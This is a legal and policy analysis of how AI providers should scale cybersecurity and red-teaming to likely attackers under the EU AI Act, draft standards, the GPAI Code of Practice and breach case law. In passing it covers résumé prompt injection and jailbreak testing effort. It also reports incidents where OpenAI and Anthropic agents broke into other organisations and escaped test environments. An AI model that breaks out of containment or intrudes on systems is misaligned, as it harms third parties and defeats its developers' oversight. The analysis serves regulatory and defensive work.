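The case for considering an attacker's motive and budget, which Article 15 doesn't mention, rests on the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability of a deliberate attack depends on whether anyone wants to attack and is able to. If solutions must be appropriate to the risks, then they must in part be appropriate to the likely attackers.

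Article 15 is hard to read as requiring providers to stop every attack, because its first paragraph requires only an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and no known technique makes a model resilient to everything. A strict reader could still argue that providers may choose their methods but must stop every attack, since only the solutions have to be "appropriate", whereas the system has to be resilient. The better view is that an attacker's motive counts as part of the probability of an attack, while severity still counts separately.

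The rules are less clear about whose motives count. A job applicant is allowed to submit a résumé but presumably not to manipulate the ranking, so he is probably an "unauthorised third party". A hospital employee authorised to edit scans is harder to classify, and a court might not regard her as a third party. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, which does not obviously describe a doctor who alters an input because she thinks it will help her patient. Providers should still consider insiders, because Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse regardless of who commits it.

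The Act comes closer to describing an attacker's resources in its ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026. The provider of a general image generator can break the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards should take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Whatever the user's motive, the provider would have to plan for one who rewords a request, but probably not for one who retrains the model.

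The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published guidance on the cybersecurity requirement in 2023, before the final text existed. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* treats a security risk assessment as necessary for compliance. It also accepts that current techniques cannot fully secure some models, and that a provider may be able to compensate with controls elsewhere in the system. The ranker's provider does this by sending the model only visible text. For some systems built on newer techniques, the guidance warns that compliance may be impossible without new controls that have been shown to work. On this view, an attacker's lack of interest may reduce the controls a provider needs, but the provider still needs to do the assessment.

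### A draft standard with "objective criteria"

A provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, authorities presume that a product that meets it complies with the rules the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC published the draft for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

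According to its scope, it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such criteria would make tests easier to compare. For the ranker, one criterion might be that no hidden passage reaches the model in a set number of trial files. But the criteria would address whether a solution achieves its goal, so a provider would still have to decide which attackers the goal should cover.

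The draft turns the list in Article 15(5) into a grid of 25 headings, covering how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of five problems, and adds another heading for generative AI. A provider could use the grid as a checklist and explain every empty box. For example, the ranker's provider might write that applicants cannot poison the training data through their own files because those files never enter it.

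The testing chapter has headings for red-team tests, acceptance criteria and "attacker knowledge assumptions". No heading mentions an attacker's budget or motive, though both would fit naturally in the chapter on threats. This is consistent with the distinction in Kerckhoffs's principle between an attacker's knowledge and their means or motive.

Two other passages in the draft support proportionality. One describes the draft's objective as "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. The other allows a provider to replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. The provider should record why the usual technique was not reasonably attainable, because an unlikely attack does not make a technique unattainable.

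The definitions in the draft need more work. The draft defines "circumstances", the word on which much of Article 15(5) depends, as "specific situational, short-term" conditions that enable or shape risk. A rival's lasting interest in stealing a model would fit better under "environment", which the draft defines to cover long-term factors. A note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm "to an organization". Read alone, the note would have the same weakness as the Gordon-Loeb model: it would leave out harm to people such as a rejected applicant or an injured patient. The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the drafters probably did not intend this omission, but a provider should not copy the note into its justification.

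According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, the draft was published on 15 May 2026, with a 15 July deadline for public comments. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) marks it "Not Harmonized", and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it under its draft number. Following the draft creates no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal lists a final version. A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in the same month. The two belong together because prEN 18282 does not set up its own risk management system.

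CEN and CENELEC (2025) also decided that certain AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive round of comments, and that they would address those comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first official version could keep the faults that reviewers have pointed out. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow the drafting. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

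### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act explicitly requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial tests as part of evaluating their models with state-of-the-art methods. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

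The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific measures. The 2026 amendments confirm that such codes create no presumption of compliance, but developers may rely on one that the authorities have assessed as adequate. A developer that does not follow the code must show another adequate way of complying.

#### Attackers and controls

The provider begins by identifying risks. Appendix 1.3.3 of the European Commission's text of the Code lists possible sources of risk, including the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", which a provider needs to estimate for the proportionality argument. But the Code requires a provider to assess four risks whatever it thinks of the attackers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider may conclude that few people want to build a biological weapon and estimate the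 probability accordingly, but it cannot leave the risk out.

Measure 6.1 requires a developer to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it must consider, including insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The developer has some discretion over state operations because it decides which ones to expect. But if its model would be useful to an army, it would struggle to justify a claim that no army would want it.

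The Code lists security controls, each with an objective. Under Measure 6.2, a developer may replace a listed control if the alternative achieves the same objective. For example, the Code suggests competitive bug bounties for checking network software, but a developer could pay specialists instead and explain the substitution in its report. The developer can also introduce controls in stages as the model becomes more capable.

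#### How hard to test

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires evaluators to match the relevant attackers' skill at drawing out what a model can do. For example, a tester checking whether a model will help with a weapon must be at least as good at getting that help as the people who might misuse the model. The proportionality argument also matches tests to the attacker's skill, but it lets the provider stop once its tests reach that level. The Code treats that level as a minimum and also requires the provider to use state-of-the-art methods, even if the likely attackers are amateurs.

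The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. That gives one full-time tester 160 hours, and a successful participant needed 100 hours to jailbreak Anthropic's single check on the whole exchange. But the 20 days also have to cover designing the evaluation and analysing the results, so one person might run out of time.

Appendix 3.3 allows the depth of safeguard testing to vary with how much the case for release relies on the safeguards. If a model knows too little chemistry to help with a weapon, even a perfect jailbreak reveals little, so the developer can put less effort into testing the model's refusals. The developer would still need evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

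For the security of networks and buildings, Appendix 4.5 calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the definition does not include budget limits. A developer therefore cannot use the word to justify skipping the tests, and one that tests less often has to show that more testing would be unnecessary.

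#### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must add a safety margin when they apply them. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers may get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

Suppose a developer accepts a jailbreak risk of up to 1% per attempt. About 300 independent failed attempts, with no successes, would be just enough to show at 95% confidence that the risk is within this limit. Showing that the risk is below 0.5% would take 598.

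#### Reasons for going ahead

Measure 7.2 is the closest thing in EU law to the ranker's one-page justification. Before release, the developer must write a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable, including the margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. It must also record how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. These documents go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

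Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if one of these conditions occurs. Other triggers include a serious incident with a similar model, a change in the tools a model can use, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, the developer normally has to update the report every six months anyway. But if the cost of an attack halves every four months, as in the earlier example, it falls by almost two-thirds between these updates, so the named conditions matter more than the six-month schedule.

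The report must also describe the evaluators' access and resources, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Readers could therefore easily recognise when a clean result came from an underpaid team with little time. The developer must explain how its controls meet the Security Goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. The table shows where the Code allows less effort and where it does not.

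| Subject | Where the developer may do less | What it must do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Judge which state operations to expect | Include insiders and well-funded non-state groups |
| Controls | Replace a listed control, or phase controls in | Achieve each control's objective |
| Tests of safeguards | Test less deeply if the case for release hardly relies on them | Use state-of-the-art methods and match the attacker's skill |
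| Security red-teaming | Set the frequency and depth according to the risk | Show that the controls meet the Security Goal |
| Model Report | Give less detail if the risk is low or the company is small | Justify the release and name the conditions that would undo the justification |

The Code also includes a precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. If a developer has no good estimate of how many people would misuse a model, it should not assume the number is zero.

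### Tests based on intelligence about real attackers

Banks face stricter testing rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval. Specialists first gather intelligence on groups that could realistically attack the firm. A red team then imitates those groups' methods for at least twelve weeks, targeting the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. Afterwards, the firm must send the authority the main findings and its plan for fixing them.

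This approach limits the provider's freedom to choose a convenient attacker to test against. Even when a firm uses its own staff as testers, the threat intelligence has to come from outside the firm, and an authority has to approve the scope. A firm's size mainly affects whether it has to take the test. A firm that has to take it cannot simulate an amateur attacker just because simulating a professional is expensive.

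The method would suit frontier developers, which are few, wealthy and of obvious interest to organised groups. It would suit the ranker's provider less well, because intelligence reports on criminal gangs would reveal little about the applicants who hide text. The provider can learn more by counting hidden passages in its own files. For a system with no known attacks yet, like the triage model, intelligence gathering would probably turn up little, and an empty report could create false confidence.

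DORA also has a general principle of proportionality in Article 4, which adjusts a financial firm's duties to its size and overall risk profile, and to the nature, scale and complexity of its activities. Bierecki (2026), in *The Relevance of the Proportionality Principle under DORA*, argues that these criteria should guide how "relevant circumstances" in the AI Act's Article 15(5) is interpreted when financial firms use high-risk AI, for example to assess whether someone can repay a loan.

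Bierecki argues that without such a link, a small local lender might need the same safeguards as an international bank, and both might have to satisfy overlapping rules from different supervisors. Small firms could complete checklists instead of dealing with their largest risks. He concludes that the requirements for firms under DORA's simplified regime should not exceed those firms' actual risk profile and organisational capacities.

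The argument for proportionality is stronger when it rests on risk than on capacity. A person who wrongly loses a loan because an attacker manipulated the model suffers the same harm whether the lender is small or large. The duties also fall on different companies, since Article 15 governs how the provider designs the system, while DORA governs the financial firm that uses it. A provider that sells one credit model to a large bank and fifty small lenders cannot sensibly build it to a different level of security for each customer. Because the customers share a model, an attacker who perfects an attack against a careless small lender may be able to use it on the bank.

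Bierecki accepts that DORA's criteria cannot lower the minimum that Article 15(5) requires. His argument therefore doesn't justify security below that minimum, but it is also less useful, because nobody has yet settled what the minimum is. His proposal is most useful for choices the lender makes, such as who may change the model's settings and how closely staff check its decisions.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

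The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers and operators who follow it to analyse threats and manage the risks. Operators may consider the cost of a control and their own "risk tolerance" when deciding whether to apply it. This supports the proportionality argument more openly than anything in Article 15, but it has a familiar defect, because a company may tolerate risks that other people have to bear. Developers must test their systems before release and keep an audit trail of the design. They must also tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so a provider could not hide its scope exclusions from operators.

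A European standard, EN 304 223, builds on this code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard comes from ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, and the UK plans to update its code to match. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to retirement. The standard applies to systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. ETSI published it on 15 January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*.

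EN 304 223 is already available, while prEN 18282 is still a draft. However, EN 304 223 was not written under the Commission's request for AI Act standards and gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. The ranker's provider can still use it as a minimum set of controls that does not depend on a fresh estimate of every attacker. ETSI is also developing a method for checking whether a product conforms to EN 304 223.

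California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

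The law does not specify a tier of attacker or a minimum testing budget, so a developer could accurately describe weak protection and still meet the duty to publish. But the developer must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change. If it had committed in the framework to defending against state-backed groups, it could not drop them from its threat model without publishing a justification.

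New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Outsiders can then challenge a developer's view of its attackers, which they can rarely do with a confidential Model Report. Developers may still need to withhold details that would help an attacker, and California lets them do so if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

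## How regulators and courts have judged such justifications

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had published a ruling on a written justification under the EU AI Act. The Commission's AI Office had asked leading developers how they protect their models and was still assessing some of the replies. Older laws on personal data, consumer protection and health records also tie the security they require to risk, and courts and regulators have already issued rulings and fines under them.

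### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. His firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a spokesman's confirmation the same day.

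More than 30 companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies got questions about safety and about twenty got questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. As she described the safety questions to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models
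- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also enclosed guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. None of the reported questions is directly about who might attack a model or why, but a developer would struggle to explain how it prevents theft without saying who might attempt it. The Commission had already named AI systems as possible thieves.

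The companies had to reply, though accounts differ on this. The requests concerned AI models, and under the European Commission's *Article 91* the provider "shall supply the information requested". *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply. Mätzler reports that the documents were headed "Simple request for information", and the Mondaq article explains that nobody has to answer a "simple" request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but models fall under a different provision. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not replying. That may be its plan, but Article 91 does not mention a second request.

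#### The follow-up to the summer's incidents

Officials quoted by Euronext said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins at other organisations before the public knew. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office then sent both companies a second set of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on Monday 9 November, quotes Virkkunen as saying the questions went out the previous Friday. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

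In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer could answer with an existing review if it had named such incidents as review triggers; otherwise, it would have to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards.

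The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Under the rules described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a company can see the file and comment on preliminary findings before a decision, so the process could take some time.

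The companies may argue that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not cover the testing phase, but says they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. KultureGeek points to another argument for the Commission, which is that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as use. If either argument succeeds, a developer's written justification must cover its test environment.

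The AI Office also has to decide how far to trust what providers report. An open letter described by Uuk complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission has begun to do so by preparing secure environments in which it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If its testers jailbroke a model on their tenth attempt after the developer had reported 300 failed attempts, the developer might have to explain the difference.

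### A breach does not prove that security was inadequate

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a security rule much like the AI Act's. It requires "appropriate" measures, taking account of the likelihood and severity of harm, the state of the art and the cost. It binds both the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data (controllers) and the companies that process the data for them.

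In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency and published personal data from its systems. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about EUR 510) in compensation for the fear that someone would misuse the data. The first Bulgarian court to hear the case dismissed the claim because outsiders had carried out the attack and VB had not proved that the agency's security was deficient.

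On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided in December 2023, the EU court held that a successful attack does not by itself show that the controller's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, and the court did not read it as requiring them to prevent every breach. If it had, the controller's reasoning before the attack would have been irrelevant.

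But the court also held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. Suppose nobody can establish after a break-in whether an agency had ever checked its servers for known flaws. The missing evidence would defeat VB's claim if VB had to prove negligence, but under the court's ruling it counts against the agency. A controller with good security but no records could therefore lose, even to a claimant with no technical knowledge.

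The national court must examine the measures in two steps. It first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences, then asks whether the content and implementation of the measures suited those risks. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court can review the choice. A policy that exists only on paper would fail the second step, and a good measure installed on only half of the controller's servers might fail it too.

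The Court of Justice held that national courts may not treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient to settle the matter. It also held that a controller is not exempt from paying compensation just because a criminal caused the damage. To be exempt, the controller must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

Most of this reasoning should carry over to the AI Act. A provider of a high-risk system must also demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so missing records are likely to count against it. However, the AI Act's cybersecurity article, unlike the GDPR, does not name cost as a factor, so a provider has less explicit support for leaving out an expensive control. The AI Act also does not itself give injured people a claim for compensation, so a rejected applicant would have to sue under another law, which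 might put the burden of proof on the applicant.

### Three British penalties

The UK applies the same security rule, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has fined several companies after attacks. Three of these cases show how a regulator examines the choices a company made before the attack.

#### British Airways

In June 2018, an attacker got into British Airways' network with the login of a supplier's employee. The airline did not require a second proof of identity for that login. The attacker found an administrator's password stored in plain text, and later changed the airline's website so that it sent customers' card details to another site. The theft of card details continued for about two weeks, until an outsider alerted the airline.

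The ICO concluded in October 2020 that British Airways should have found these weaknesses itself. It listed measures that could have prevented or limited the attack, including a second proof of identity, tighter limits on what each user could access, and rigorous testing through simulated attacks. The ICO considered that none of these would have involved excessive cost or technical difficulty. Some were available in Microsoft software that the airline already used, so an argument about their cost would have been unlikely to succeed.

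British Airways disputed the seriousness of the breach, describing thefts of card data as commonplace and an unavoidable fact of life. This has some merit as an argument about harm, since banks usually refund stolen money, but it weakens the airline's case on security, because a risk-based rule requires more protection against more common attacks.

The ICO first proposed a fine of £183.4 million. In its final decision, it started from £30 million, deducted 20% for mitigating factors such as the airline's cooperation, and then deducted another £4 million because of the pandemic. Neither deduction was based on a finding that an attack had been unlikely.

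#### Advanced

Advanced supplies software to the National Health Service and other care providers. In August 2022, criminals entered its health subsidiary's systems through a customer account that did not have multi-factor authentication. They took data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. The attack also disrupted the NHS 111 telephone service.

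Advanced could show that it had installed the extra login check on many of its systems, but the ICO found that this was not enough because the attackers had used an account without it. The ICO also criticised the company's scanning for weaknesses and its handling of software updates. An attacker needs only one unprotected entry point, so covering most of a network can leave it exposed even if that may look proportionate to the company paying for the security. A company that records that "most accounts" have a control also hasn't explained why the rest lack it.

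The ICO fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025, about half of what it had proposed. It gave the company credit for working with the NHS and the police after the attack, and Advanced agreed not to appeal.

#### Capita

Capita, an outsourcing company, runs pension schemes and other services for many organisations. In March 2023 an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. An alarm went off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the machine, against its own target of one hour. By then the attackers had a foothold in the network, and they later stole data on 6.6 million people.

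The ICO's decision of October 2025 relied heavily on what Capita already knew. Staff or testers had pointed out at least three times that the company did not separate its most powerful administrator accounts from ordinary ones, but it had not fixed the problem. Its security centre was understaffed and had been missing its response targets for months. Some systems with millions of records had only one penetration test, when they went into service. Test findings stayed within the business unit that had ordered the test, so other units with the same weakness did not learn of it.

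The ICO used all of Capita's targets, warnings and test reports as evidence against it. The company admitted liability and settled for £14 million, down from a proposed £45 million. The reduction reflected Capita's improvements after the attack, its support for the people affected and its cooperation with the authorities.

| Company | People affected | Fine first proposed | Final fine | Final fine per person |
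|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways (2020) | About 430,000 | £183.4 million | £20 million | £47 |
| Advanced (2025) | 79,404 | £6.09 million | £3.07 million | £39 |
| Capita (2025) | 6.6 million | £45 million | £14 million | £2 |

The fine per person varies more than twentyfold, so a provider cannot use past fines to put a price on the harm from an attack. None of the three companies took its case to a tribunal, so no judge has tested the ICO's view of what each should have spent.

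### American courts and the cost of security

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices. Under the statute, which does not mention computers, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's hotels stored card details in readable text, used easily guessed passwords, and ran at least one system that had gone more than three years without a security update. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies what level of security the law required.

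In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected that defence. It held that the statute gave Wyndham fair notice of a cost-benefit test, which weighs the probability and expected size of the harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. Hand's negligence formula uses the same quantities. The court accepted that some cases would be close, but found that Wyndham, which had been hacked three times, could not claim surprise, at least after the second attack.

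The ruling allowed the FTC's case to proceed without deciding whether Wyndham's security had been unreasonable. The company settled later that year without a fine and accepted regular audits for 20 years. Even so, the decision supports the proportionality argument in principle, because the court treated both the likelihood of harm and the cost of preventing it as relevant. It also suggests that an AI provider cannot wait for detailed rules before weighing the two.

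Somebody installed a file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, against the company's written policy. The program exposed a file with personal data on 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court struck down the order because it did not specify what the company had to do.

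The court imagined the FTC returning to complain that LabMD had left out a particular security measure. Each side would bring an expert, and the two would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed the measure. Because the order never mentioned it, a judge could not punish the company for leaving it out. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent, so the ruling does not endorse its security.

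The same difficulty would arise if a regulator ordered an AI developer to do "adequate" red-teaming. Two experts could disagree indefinitely about whether 160 hours was enough. An order to commission 1,000 hours of testing from outside specialists who have the design documents, and to repeat the test after each change of model, would be much easier to enforce. The ruling binds only part of the American court system and concerns orders, not the underlying duty, but it is a good reason for a provider to make measurable commitments before a regulator imposes them.

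### Documented alternatives in health care

American health law comes closest to allowing a written justification as a substitute for a control. The Security Rule, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle electronic patient data for them. It divides many of its measures into "required" and "addressable" ones. For an addressable measure such as encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key, the organisation must

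1. assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own circumstances
2. adopt it if so
3. otherwise document why not, and adopt an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable and appropriate.

The organisation may consider its size, its technology, the cost of the measure, and the probability and seriousness of the risk. For example, a clinic might have an old scanner that stops working if anyone encrypts its disk. The clinic could record the manufacturer's confirmation of this, disconnect the scanner from the network, lock the room and set a date for replacing it. It would have to keep the record for six years and update it when circumstances change. Cost alone would not be enough to justify leaving the disk unencrypted, because the clinic must also consider alternatives.

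The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost data on almost 35,000 people in 2012 and 2013, when a thief stole an unencrypted laptop and two people lost unencrypted memory sticks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital $4.3 million. HHS pointed out that the hospital's written encryption policies dated back to 2006 and that its own risk analyses had rated unencrypted devices as a high risk, but the hospital was slow to act on them.

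In *M.D. Anderson v. HHS* (2021), an appeals court threw out the fine. The rule required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the hospital had one, which included encryption tools and staff training. The court held that the mechanism did not have to protect every device without fail. It also found that HHS had treated similar organisations more leniently without explaining why, misread the limits on fines, and wrongly treated the loss of data as a disclosure to somebody else.

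This result is almost the opposite of Capita's, although both organisations had known about a weakness for years. The wording of the rules largely explains the difference, since a duty to have a mechanism is easier to meet than a duty to provide appropriate security. The AI Act's cybersecurity article requires the system itself to be resilient, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the American ruling. The American case also did not test the option of documenting an alternative to encryption, because the hospital had decided it should encrypt its devices.

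In January 2025, HHS proposed to remove most of this freedom because it was concerned that some organisations treated "addressable" as optional. The proposal would make nearly all the measures compulsory, with specific exceptions, and would require a scan for weaknesses at least every six months and a penetration test at least once a year. HHS estimated that this would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Its regulatory agenda later gave a non-binding target of May 2026 for a final rule. The proposal has no legal force unless HHS adopts it, so an organisation that wants to document an alternative should first check which version of the rule applies.

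Another change in American law rewards preparation. Since January 2021, when HHS decides on fines and audits, it has had to consider whether an organisation can show that it had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months.

### What makes a record persuasive

#### Records made before the event

A record is most valuable as evidence if the company made it before anything went wrong. A justification written afterwards may be honest, but its author knows which attack succeeded and has a strong incentive to describe it as unforeseeable. This applies almost unchanged to AI, because the AI Act and the Code of Practice already require the main documents before release. The developer should also be able to prove the date and keep earlier versions, since a file that can be edited without trace is weak evidence of what the company believed at the time.

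#### Evidence about the system itself

The evidence must also cover the system the attacker reached. Capita had test reports, but some were years old or had stayed in another part of the company. Advanced had a good control, but not on the account the attacker used. For AI, a change of version is enough to weaken the evidence. A clean test of version 2 of the résumé ranker would show little about version 3, though it could still help explain why the provider chose its controls.

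#### Action on known weaknesses

Regulators are hardest on companies that knew about a weakness and did not fix it. Capita's warnings and M.D. Anderson's risk analyses helped the authorities build their cases, so a lawyer might advise a company not to write such things down. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, however, a company without records cannot prove that its measures were appropriate. It is safer to record the weakness along with who will fix it, by when, and what limits the damage until then. If the company decides not to fix it, the record should explain why.

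This lesson needs adapting for AI because British Airways and Advanced left out measures that were well known, affordable and effective, while nobody has a complete remedy for prompt injection or jailbreaks. A regulator could not reasonably fine a provider just because its model can be jailbroken. The regulator could ask what the provider did once it knew of the weakness, such as whether it kept hidden text away from the résumé ranker's model. Where no such workaround exists, the provider may have to restrict what the system can do or keep it off the market.

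#### Review after a change

A test also loses its value if nobody repeats it. Capita tested some systems only when they went into service, and Wyndham suffered two more intrusions after the first. In November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed after their incidents, which suggests that it will look for the same fault. AI systems probably need more frequent reviews than a pension database, but a provider should promise only the reviews it can carry out. Capita had set a sensible one-hour target, which made its 58-hour delay look much worse.

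#### Arguments about the likely attacker

No company in these cases escaped liability by showing that it was unlikely to be attacked. This is partly because airlines, hotels and health services hold data that criminals can sell or use for extortion, so a claim that attackers had no interest would have been implausible. The triage model's provider could more convincingly claim that attackers have no interest in altering scans, but it has no precedent to cite. Both the Court of Justice and the *Wyndham* court did accept likelihood as a legitimate part of the assessment.

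### The cases nobody publishes

Published cases are a poor sample of security decisions. Regulators usually investigate after something has gone wrong, and they publish a long decision mainly when they intend to punish someone. Suppose that 1,000 careful companies each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and 100 careless ones each have a 20% chance. On average, 10 careful and 20 careless companies will be breached. If the regulator fines the 20 careless companies and closes the other 10 cases without publishing them, every company in the public record will have been careless. The record will omit the 10 careful companies whose justifications satisfied the regulator and the 990 that never had to give one.

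Hindsight makes arguments based on a low chance of attack harder to defend. If 1,000 providers each correctly estimate that chance at 0.1% a year, on average one of them will still be attacked each year. That provider will then have to defend an estimate that looks foolish, although it was as accurate as the others. Providers can prepare for this by recording the evidence for their estimate, its range of uncertainty, and the harm they would expect from an attack. Regulators could help by publishing anonymised accounts of breaches in which they found the security adequate.
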